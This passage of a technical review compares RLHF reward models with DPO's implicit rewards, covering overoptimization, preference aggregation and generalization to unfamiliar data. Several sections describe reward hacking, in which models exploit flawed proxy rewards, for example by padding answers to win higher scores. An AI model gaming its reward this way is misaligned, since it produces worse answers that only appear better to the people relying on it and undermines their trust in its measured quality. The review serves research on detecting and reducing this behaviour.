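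Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified setting in which the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In this setting, the limit applies however a developer uses the comparisons, whether through DPO or RLHF. Independence is a severe assumption because one answer's reward then gives no information about a similar answer's, and reward models depend on such similarities.

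Both experiments use a gold model in place of people, and it may share more of the proxies' mistakes than people do. Aouad and colleagues found roughly the same pattern of growth when random noise changed about a third of the labels, but neither experiment tests systematic errors, such as annotators choosing an answer that only appears to do what they want.

### What comparisons cannot identify

Some faults would remain even with unlimited data. Comparisons record how consistently annotators choose one answer over another, and the Bradley-Terry model treats that consistency as strength of preference. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer a poem without a spelling mistake, while only 62% prefer a medical answer with the correct dose, because many of them can't tell which dose is correct. The reward gap is then about 2 points for the spelling and 0.5 for the dose, and nothing in the comparisons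 indicates that the dose matters more.

Another gap is in the rewards for answers that nobody has compared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, model each pair of answers as a treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome, as in a medical trial. They show that the data identify reward differences if several conditions hold. One condition is that every combination of the features that matter to annotators has some chance of appearing. In the length example, no answer combined few useful points with many words.

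Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a milder case on UltraFeedback, where answers are rated for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, then trained reward models on datasets that differed in how strongly the two ratings were correlated. The table shows how often the models picked the better of two new answers.

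| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation in the test | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation in the test | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test on similar data would hardly reveal the problem, since accuracy in the middle row barely changes. The risk is realistic, because the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. In this experiment, unlimited data would separate the two features, because they were never perfectly correlated.

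What a reward model learns also depends on who writes the prompts. Medical experts ask more specialized questions than other users and may prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on both groups can then learn to associate technical answers with specialized questions rather than with expert users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated something similar with annotators who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. When each group labelled only its own kind of prompt, reward models did little better than chance on the other group's prompts, with accuracies just below 55%, even when given the annotator's objective. Mixing the prompts helped, as did designs that represented the text separately from the objective.

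### One score for people who disagree

Lambert and Calandra report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models often reach at most 60% to 75% agreement with held-out test labels. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement among annotators, which a single score has to average over. In the InstructGPT project, annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives rewards of 1.55 to B, 1.24 to A and 0 to C, because B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over annotators in this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked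 below it on each ballot.

B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But no annotator shares the resulting order of B, A, C, and A would have come first if the developers had left C out of the data. The reward therefore depends on both what people want and which answers the developers chose to compare.

A fitted reward can even contradict a unanimous preference. Rawat describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. He simulates their example, which has six answers and two groups of annotators. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the Bradley-Terry reward ranked one answer above another that both groups preferred, in all 30 runs. The mistake was small because the two answers had almost identical features, but more data did not remove it. A voting rule that enforces unanimous preferences avoided the mistake in every run.

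Richer features can reduce this kind of error, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Pourpart, 2026) proves that by letting a reward model distinguish more answers, they may also expose it to more circular preferences, which no single score can fit. The result also applies to DPO. As Rawat points out, DPO changes how developers compute the reward but doesn't settle whose preferences should count.

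### DPO over-optimizes too

Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings of beta, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the trained models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well.

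With a weak penalty, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization. Neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's ranking accuracy reliably tracked the win rate, so developers could not have seen the decline in the usual training statistics.

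Length was part of the problem here as well. It explained more of the variation in the implicit reward when the model was small or was kept close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length. But a length penalty did not prevent over-optimization, so length cannot have been the only cause.

DPO can fail in its own way because its loss covers only the answers in the data. Suppose two annotators compare the same two answers and disagree, and nobody has compared a third answer. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model gives the first two equal probabilities. Each could have 50%, or both could have almost none and the third answer the rest. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a single comparison and found that DPO, IPO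 and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

An explicit reward model also has to guess the scores of answers outside the comparison data. But RLHF samples answers from the model under training and penalizes it for departing from the reference model, even on answers nobody has compared. This is an advantage in principle, though Gao and colleagues' results show that the penalty does not prevent over-optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished answers.

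### Refitting and combining reward models

A separate reward model does make some repairs easier. Developers can collect comparisons of the new model's answers, refit the reward and train again. Gao and colleagues calculated that if the coefficients in their formula stayed constant, each round would slow the decline, and splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. On that assumption, every round could add as much as the first.

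In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods made little real gain after the third. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the other ways of choosing training data. In the length example, a pooled dataset would contain both plain and padded answers, which the reward model needs to separate length from content.

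Developers can also combine several reward models. Suppose the word counter is paired with a second model that learned the annotators' true reward. The padded 600-word answer scores 6 on the word counter and 1.5 on the second model, while the plain 300-word answer scores 3 on both. Averaging the two scores still favours the padded answer, by 3.75 to 3, but taking the lower score favours the plain one, by 3 to 1.5. If both models had learned to count words, neither method would help. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

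None of this repairs a language model that has already trained on a bad reward. Wolf and colleagues found that models which continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization, and that restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was more robust. A DPO developer can also restart from the original model and add the new comparisons to the old ones. But only a developer with a separate reward model can discover that it ranks a padded answer above a plain one and refit it before any language model has learned to pad.

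## Which reward ranks answers better on unfamiliar data

Researchers test how well explicit and implicit rewards handle unfamiliar answers by training both on the same comparisons, then counting how often each scores the preferred answer higher in new pairs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### From one chat collection to another

Lin and colleagues carried out the first systematic comparison. They trained both kinds of reward on Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B (the numbers are billions of parameters), using three collections of comparisons. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and people labelled HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. They then tested how accurately each reward ranked held-out pairs from the collection it was trained on and pairs from five others, which included summaries and long answers written with the help of a web browser. The table shows the accuracy averaged over the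 three models.

| Trained on | Familiar data: explicit | Familiar data: implicit | Unfamiliar data: explicit | Unfamiliar data: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

On familiar data, the explicit and implicit rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52% of runs. On unfamiliar data, it was more accurate in over 90% of runs. Across all the shifts that Lin and colleagues tried, the implicit reward was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst. Both rewards lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, about 10 points for the explicit reward and about 13 for the implicit one, so switching to an explicit reward avoids only a small part of the loss.

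The gap was 3.7 points for Gemma-2B, 3.2 for Mistral-7B and 1.4 for Gemma-7B, with no clear effect of model size. The gap also varied with the data. Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about a point better on two other chat collections after training on Chatbot Arena, but 5 points worse on one of them after training on HH-RLHF.

These collections differ in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B with only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and with only the responses changed, to new answers by Llama 3 models. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

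They then tested whether the difference matters when a reward is used to label new training data. Gemma-2B, already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, wrote eight answers to each of a new set of prompts. The answers that the reward scored highest and lowest formed a pair, and the model took DPO steps on those pairs. After two rounds, the model trained with the explicit reward won 13.86% of its AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4, up from 10.09%. The model trained with its own implicit reward reached 11.13%. Both used the same update rule, so the better result came from better labels. However, the test covered only one small model, and Gemma-2B had the largest gap in ranking accuracy of the three models.

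### Why an implicit reward depends on particular words

Lin and colleagues measured the gap but did not explain it. Razin and colleagues, who include Yong Lin, looked for the cause by examining how one training step changes the score of an answer outside the training data.

Suppose the step uses a pair in which annotators preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and call the new answer $\bar y$. Let $h(y)$ be the network's internal representation of the prompt and the answer, a long list of numbers that tends to encode meaning. If training changes only the final layer, an explicit reward changes by an amount proportional to

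$$h(\bar y)\cdot\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

The dot product is large when two representations point in similar directions. The new answer's score therefore rises if its representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's, even if the new answer shares no words with either.

For an implicit reward, the change is proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j}\rho^{w}_{ij}\; h(\bar y_{<i})\cdot h(y_{w,<j})\;-\;\sum_{i,j}\rho^{l}_{ij}\; h(\bar y_{<i})\cdot h(y_{l,<j})$$

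where $h(\bar y_{<i})$ represents the text before the $i$-th token of the new answer. The formula compares every position in the new answer with every position in the two training answers, and the weight $\rho$ depends on which tokens stand there. The weight is positive if the tokens are the same. If they differ it can be negative, especially when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place. Synonyms are like this. A language model's probabilities have to add up to one, so making one word more likely takes probability away from the words that could replace it.

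For example, treat "yes", "no", "certainly" and "nope" as single tokens, and suppose that annotators preferred "yes" to "no" and that the representation is a single number for agreement: 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "certainly", −0.9 for "nope" and −1 for "no". The explicit reward of "certainly" then rises by 1.8 units and that of "nope" falls by 1.8, which is what the annotators would want. The DPO step raises the logit of "yes", lowers that of "no" and leaves the other logits unchanged. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 30% and "no" 10%, normalization then lowers the log-probability of every other token by the same 0.2 units, so the step doesn't change the difference between the implicit rewards of "certainly" and "nope".

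Razin and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It assumes that the internal representations stay fixed, every training answer is one token long, and both kinds of reward can rank all the training pairs correctly. Training uses gradient descent with small enough steps, and the test consists of single tokens that never appeared as answers in training. Both rewards then fit the training data perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly at least the test pairs that the widest-margin boundary between preferred and rejected training answers would rank correctly. This guarantee depends on the representations, and if they don't separate agreement from disagreement, the explicit reward may do no better than chance either.

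The theorem concerns only new answers. Shawn Im and Yixuan Li proved under similar conditions that an implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts if the possible answers are the same as in training.

### A test with four ways to say yes

Real answers have many tokens, and real training changes the whole network, so Razin and colleagues started with a small experiment that allowed for both. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred replies were four ways of saying yes, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected replies were four ways of saying no. They trained four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 such prompts.

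Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original replies perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. When the researchers reworded the replies, the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked about 2% of pairs correctly.

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards had learned a pattern that favored the wrong answers in the test. Two of the four rejected replies in training began with "My judgement", and no preferred reply began with "My", so training had probably made "My" an unlikely opening. Both of the reworded preferred replies in the test began with "My response would be", which would lower the score of every correct answer. This supports the claim that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens, but other paraphrases might have given an accuracy much closer to 50%.

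### Paraphrases, translations, mathematics and code

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three runs of each. They tested token-level shift with the paraphrased and translated answers described earlier. They tested domain shift with mathematics and code from *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, and with a second mathematics collection called RewardMATH. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH.

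| Test data | Chat training: explicit | Chat training: implicit | Mathematics training: explicit | Mathematics training: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The first two rows fit the theory. After chat training, the explicit reward won all 18 comparisons on paraphrases, 16 of 18 on Spanish translations and 13 of 18 on French ones. It also won all 18 on familiar data. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the held-out chat answers, which resemble the training answers in content but use different words. After mathematics training, both rewards were nearly perfect on RewardMATH, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance on a different set of mathematics problems.

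Razin and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the explicit reward's advantage. The advantage remained when the explicit reward used the average of the representations at every token instead of only the last one, and when the implicit reward was trained without a reference model. They also tested a third kind of reward, which gives the language model an answer and uses the probability that it responds "Yes, this is correct" as the score. After chat training, this reward scored 71.4% on familiar data, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift, much like the explicit reward. It uses the language model's ordinary output layer, so the advantage doesn't require a special scoring layer. Both of the more robust rewards are computed after the model has processed the answer as input, whereas the implicit reward depends on how likely the model is to write it.

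The domain-shift result after chat training is much harder to explain, because here the implicit reward led by an average of 10 points. On mathematics from *RewardBench*, the implicit reward scored 73.7% and the explicit one 51.3%. On code, the scores were 83.0% and 75.4%, and on RewardMATH they were 59.3% and 59.4%. About three quarters of the average lead therefore came from the 200 *RewardBench* mathematics pairs. Because there was no lead on the other mathematics set, it is unlikely that implicit rewards are simply better at judging mathematics.

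Answer length could have helped the implicit reward on *RewardBench*. *RewardBench* uses preferred answers that are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, to catch reward models that favour longer answers. A reward that favoured shorter answers would therefore do well on it. Length can directly affect an implicit reward, which adds up a term for every token. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open and call for more work on when implicit rewards have the advantage.

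### Ranking well without generating well

Another explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards is that a DPO-trained model has to write good answers as well as rank them. Where writing is harder than checking, the difficulty of writing might limit how accurately the model ranks answers. Swamy and colleagues have a similar hypothesis about why RLHF produces better models, but the explanation here concerns only the accuracy of the scores.

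Razin and colleagues showed that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the model's chance of writing a correct answer satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct}) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The reward measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. An answer that started out extremely unlikely can become several times as likely and still rarely be produced.

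They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every network. The formula can be illustrated with a model that starts by guessing at random. Ten points can be listed in about 3.6 million orders, and each cycle corresponds to 20 of them. If the network has only one cycle, a random guess is right about once in 181,000 tries. If beta is 1 and training gives correct routes an implicit reward 2 points higher than incorrect ones, the model is right about once in 25,000 tries. It still hardly ever finds the cycle, although its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

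In the experiment, Pythia-1B was trained on 1,000 networks of ten points. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs of answers correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. The DPO-trained model produced no correct routes when prompted for one through each of the 1,200 networks.

So an implicit reward does not need a model that can write good answers. The difficulty of writing them therefore does not explain the ranking gap, at least for tasks like this one, but Razin and colleagues note that it could still explain differences between the trained models.

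### Why the two studies disagree about new domains

Lin and colleagues found that the explicit reward was better on unfamiliar data, while Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward as good or better in new domains. The results differ partly because the two studies tested different kinds of unfamiliar data. Most of Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar data was still ordinary English conversation or question answering. The authors and prompts were new, which changed the wording and topics, but annotators were still judging whether a reply was helpful. By Razin and colleagues' definitions, much of this is closer to a token-level shift than to a change of domain, such as moving from chat to code.

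But this can't be the whole answer, because Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B on the reasoning section of *RewardBench*, which covers mathematics and code. The table compares their results with the average of Razin and colleagues' results on the same two subjects.

| Study and training data | Approximate number of training pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 70% | 65% |
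| Lin and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 83% | 72% |
| Lin and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 22,000 | 62% | 74% |
| Razin and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 63% | 78% |

Both studies trained on UltraFeedback but reached opposite results. The explicit reward's results differ by 20 points between the studies and the implicit reward's by only about 7, so the disagreement comes mainly from the explicit reward doing badly in one of them. Too little training data is a plausible reason. The explicit reward was ahead in the two rows with at least 100,000 pairs and behind in the two with far fewer. The explicit reward's scoring layer has to learn from the comparisons alone, while an implicit reward uses an output layer that has already learned to predict mathematics and code. A few thousand chat comparisons may be enough to learn to rank other chat answers but not computer programs.

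Four rows are too few to establish this, particularly as the studies also differed in tuning. Lin and colleagues chose settings for each kind of reward separately, based on accuracy on familiar UltraFeedback pairs. They trained the explicit reward for one pass through the data and the implicit reward for two, with a beta of 0.03. Razin and colleagues trained both rewards for five passes through a much smaller set of 2,000 pairs, used a beta of 0.01, and stopped with more than 99% of the training pairs ranked correctly. Fitting so few pairs that closely could make any reward rely on chance patterns in the data. However, the result held when they repeated the chat experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with other learning rates and betas. The two studies also used different base models, and Razin and colleagues left out texts of more than 512 tokens.

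A third study, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested 13-billion-parameter models trained on the same comparisons, either as explicit reward models or through DPO. GPT-4o wrote most of the test answers, both correct and incorrect, and a correct answer and its incorrect counterpart often differed only by a subtle error. Each answer came in a short version, a long one and a long one with formatting, so a reward could not succeed by favouring one style.

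| Trained on | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, scored without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward beat the explicit reward by 2 to 5 points on all four collections. The benchmark covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, so it largely tests new domains for rewards trained mostly on chat. The result agrees with Razin and colleagues' and makes it less likely that length explains theirs, because the benchmark balances short and long answers. Each training set had 60,000 pairs, which is between the sizes in the other two studies, so the result is compatible with the explicit reward needing more data. However, the explicit reward led for HH-RLHF in Lin and colleagues' reasoning test.

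The last column confirms that a DPO-trained model alone is not enough to recover the reward. Without the reference model, the implicit reward lost 6 to 14 points and fell below the explicit reward every time. This doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues' experiment without a reference model. They also left it out during training, so the model could adapt, whereas Liu and colleagues removed it only after training, from a score defined as a ratio between the two models.

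### Results from other benchmarks

Public rankings cover many more models but control far less for differences between them. *RewardBench* reported that DPO-trained models did well on every section except the one built from older preference datasets. But the models were trained on different data, so their results can't be attributed to the training method alone. Some developers also hadn't disclosed which reference model they used.

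In most sections of the successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, a reward must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing scores only 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100 models on it, and the 21 they list as the best are all explicit reward models or language models prompted to act as judges. These kinds of models rank answers best in practice, but developers tuned many of them for ranking, whereas they usually tune DPO models to write good answers.

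*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compared a more closely matched pair, an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained model, both from the Tulu 3 family and with 8 billion parameters. For each question, language models wrote four good answers in different styles, then four versions of the question that each called for one of those styles. For instance, a lawyer drafting a document might need a terse definition of armed robbery, while someone running a workshop for teenagers might need a chatty explanation.

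The explicit reward picked the right answer out of four 39.3% of the time, and the implicit reward 31.1%. In pairwise comparisons, they scored 62.7% and 55.4%. The implicit reward's 31.1% is not far above the 25% that a reward would score if it didn't depend on the question, since it would pick the same answer for all four versions of a question and be right for one. Zhou and Li computed the implicit reward as a sum over tokens, which may also have put it at a disadvantage because the answers varied widely in length.

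Zhou and Li also reworded the questions without changing the answers. The two DPO-trained models in their study kept the same ranking across three wordings 59% and 56% of the time, about as often as the better explicit reward models. This fits the theory, which ties the weakness of implicit rewards to the words in the answers. But it isn't strong evidence, because a reward that didn't depend on the question at all would keep the same ranking every time.

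The DPO variant also matters. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the implicit rewards of several variants on UltraFeedback and on two datasets absent from their training data. Two variants, DPOP and DPO with an added imitation term, lost more accuracy than the others. Results for standard DPO may therefore not apply to its variants.

### An experiment that could settle the question

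The existing studies vary the amount of data, the base model, the tuning and the kind of shift at once. A decisive experiment would vary them separately. Researchers could use one family of language models, from about 1 billion to at least 70 billion parameters, since none of the matched comparisons above went beyond 13 billion. They would train both kinds of reward on the same sets of 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 chat comparisons, and tune each separately on familiar data with the same computing budget.

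The test would combine the two kinds of shift by having each reward rank answers in chat, mathematics and code, first in the original wording and then in several independent paraphrases. People or automatic checks would confirm that the correct answer was still correct after paraphrasing. The same models would write the correct and incorrect answers, at matched lengths, so that neither authorship nor length could reveal which was correct. The test sets would also need to be larger. If the two rewards rank a fifth of the pairs differently, a set of 200 pairs measures the difference between their accuracies with a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the average gap Lin and colleagues found. With 5,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

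If dependence on tokens is the main cause, paraphrasing should hurt the implicit reward more than the explicit one in every domain, including those where the implicit reward ranks answers better before paraphrasing. If the explicit reward only needs more data to transfer to new subjects, it should overtake the implicit one on mathematics and code somewhere between 2,000 and 200,000 comparisons. If the implicit reward still leads on mathematics and code with the most data and with paraphrased answers of matched length, then it transfers better to new domains, and a developer who moves from chat to code would have a reason to prefer it.

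## Which training method yields better answers on unfamiliar data

Ranking tests don't show how well a trained model writes. The first test of written answers on unfamiliar data favoured DPO. In 2023 the researchers who introduced DPO trained two copies of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, one with DPO and the other with PPO. They then had both models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the one that came with the article.

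| | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 61% | 36% |
| PPO | about 57% | 26% |

DPO's lead over PPO grew from 4 points to 10 on unfamiliar data, even though PPO had trained on extra unlabeled Reddit prompts. The researchers called this initial evidence, and the result depends heavily on how well they trained PPO. PPO also did worse than DPO in their film-review experiment, even when it trained on the true scores.

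But a year later, Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks once they normalized the training signal, used large batches and let the reference model slowly follow the model in training (recounted in Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*). The comparisons included safety preferences and programming problems, and in some of them PPO had a perfect reward signal. The results show that a well-tuned PPO competes much better with DPO than the 2023 test suggested, but Xu's team didn't repeat that test's move from Reddit to news.

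### When each method should win

Shi and colleagues worked out which method performs better with unlimited data and perfect optimization, so that only the limits of the two networks matter. Their cases differ in whether the reward model can express the true reward and whether the language model can express the best possible model for that reward. They score each resulting model by its true reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference model.

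| Reward model can express the true reward | Language model can express the best model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | Tie, but online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one is more flexible | Either can win |

The earlier example with answers J, K and L, where RLHF on the true reward did far better than DPO, belongs in the second row. Fresh samples don't always help in such a case. Shi and colleagues found an example where online DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed for it. In the third row, RLHF trains against a wrong reward, while DPO fits the comparisons directly.

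Shi and colleagues expect the second row to be more common than the third. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a language model has to choose each token based on how the rest of the answer is likely to go, which is harder to represent.

The researchers tested the theory on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the language model's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole language model but only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better. These results agree with the table, though the researchers chose which network to limit.

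Their explanation of the 2023 film-review result is less convincing. They attribute DPO's win to a weak reward model, but that doesn't explain why DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true scores. Under their own theory, RLHF can't lose if both the reward and the optimization are perfect, so poor optimization by PPO is the more likely cause.

Limited data can also separate the methods. Shi and colleagues consider answers of two tokens, where the first token has $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect its reward. With $n$ comparisons, the errors in the learned rewards are, up to constants and minor factors,

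$$\text{explicit reward: at most } \sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}$$

The explicit reward model can benefit from most features being irrelevant, but DPO can't, because the best probability for the first token also depends on how good the second token is likely to be, which can involve all $d$ features.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, 10 of them matter, and the constants equal one. With 1,000 comparisons, the explicit reward's error is at most 0.26 and DPO's is at least 1. But DPO's bound, $d/n$, shrinks faster than the explicit reward's square-root bound as comparisons are added, and the two cross at about 14,500 comparisons. Beyond that point the theorem no longer shows that either method is better. It also assumes that the reward model's training favours rewards with few active features, which the standard loss does not do explicitly. In an experiment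 with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, the explicit reward gained an advantage over DPO as the number of comparisons fell.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier compared how far each trained model falls short of the highest possible reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and that the logarithm of the language model's probabilities is, up to normalization, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. Apart from constants and a penalty term that both methods share, the shortfalls are

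$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

If a developer sets DPO's beta to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's shortfall is also $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the method with fewer features to learn has the advantage. For example, if the language model needs four times as many features as the reward model, DPO's shortfall is about twice the other method's.

The result changes if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features. RLHF then has an extra error that more data can't remove, while DPO's extra error shrinks as the developer lowers beta. This agrees with the third row of the table.

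Neither analysis covers a new domain, since both evaluate the model on the kind of prompts it was trained on. But they do suggest two things to look for in experiments: whether the reward model or the language model has the harder task, and how many comparisons each learns from.

### Why a reward model might help at all

Swamy and colleagues started from the puzzle of how an explicit reward model could improve on DPO when both learn from the same comparisons. The reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons and the starting model lack. Sampling fresh answers doesn't help, because the reward model, not people, labels them. By the data-processing inequality, passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information but not add any.

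Yet it helped in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, used the DPO loss throughout, and had GPT-4o compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest reward model scores formed a pair. The table shows the win rates, averaged over three runs.

| | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
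|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the original comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO-trained model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The reward model improved even the models that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons. The smaller DPO model gained almost 10 points, compared with 2.5 from a second pass of ordinary DPO.

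Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Almost tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate by only about half a point, which counts against the idea that fresh samples make the best model easier to find even if they contain no new information. They also tested whether reward models make better use of varied data, by replacing the original comparisons with a narrower set containing only the starting model's own answers, labelled by GPT-4o. The benefit remained, with DPO reaching 56.8% and online DPO raising that to 65.2%.

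Another explanation is that DPO does a poor job of keeping the model close to the reference model. Yuda Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that methods using only fixed data need comparisons that cover every answer the model might write, while online methods need less coverage. Swamy and colleagues reply that both of the methods they compared used the same penalty, and that in other work, adding a penalty on fresh samples to DPO has not fully closed the gap. Their first point is weak because the DPO loss restrains the model only on the answers it trains on, and the two methods trained on different answers.

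One study could not rule out that explicit rewards generalize better than implicit ones. In its experiments, explicit rewards fitted held-out comparisons better and were better at picking the best of several samples. These results do not explain why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

Swamy and colleagues propose that a simple judge narrows the search. For example, if a good summary states the main event and leaves out digressions, checking a summary for these two things may be much simpler than writing one for every possible post. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, the comparisons will be enough to find a simple judge. Reinforcement learning then searches only among language models that are best for some simple judge, whereas DPO searches among all the language models it can express, including many that fit the comparisons through some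 complicated and wrong judge. Shi and colleagues' two-token task is a worked example. Swamy and colleagues also use this idea to explain why explicit rewards fit held-out comparisons better, though Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle experiment counts against it as an explanation of ranking accuracy.

Some evidence supports the proposal. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one as large as the language model. The researchers also tried two tasks where judging should be no simpler than writing. When summaries had only two words, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other task, summaries were scored by their overlap with a hidden summary written by a person, so a perfect judge would have to know the hidden text. Online DPO did not improve the results on that task.

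Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of the answers the model might write, and fresh samples add less. In the other task, the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries, so its labels were probably poor. The proposal fits all the experiments, but coverage could also explain many of them.

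### How much of the lead survives when DPO gets fresh samples

In a 2024 study, Yunhao Tang and colleagues found that training on fixed data made models better at ranking answers but not at writing them, and concluded that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. If they are right, RLHF's advantage should shrink when DPO gets fresh samples too. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, the advantage disappeared on AlpacaEval, where online DPO beat GRPO by 8 points, but GRPO led by 4 points on Arena-Hard.

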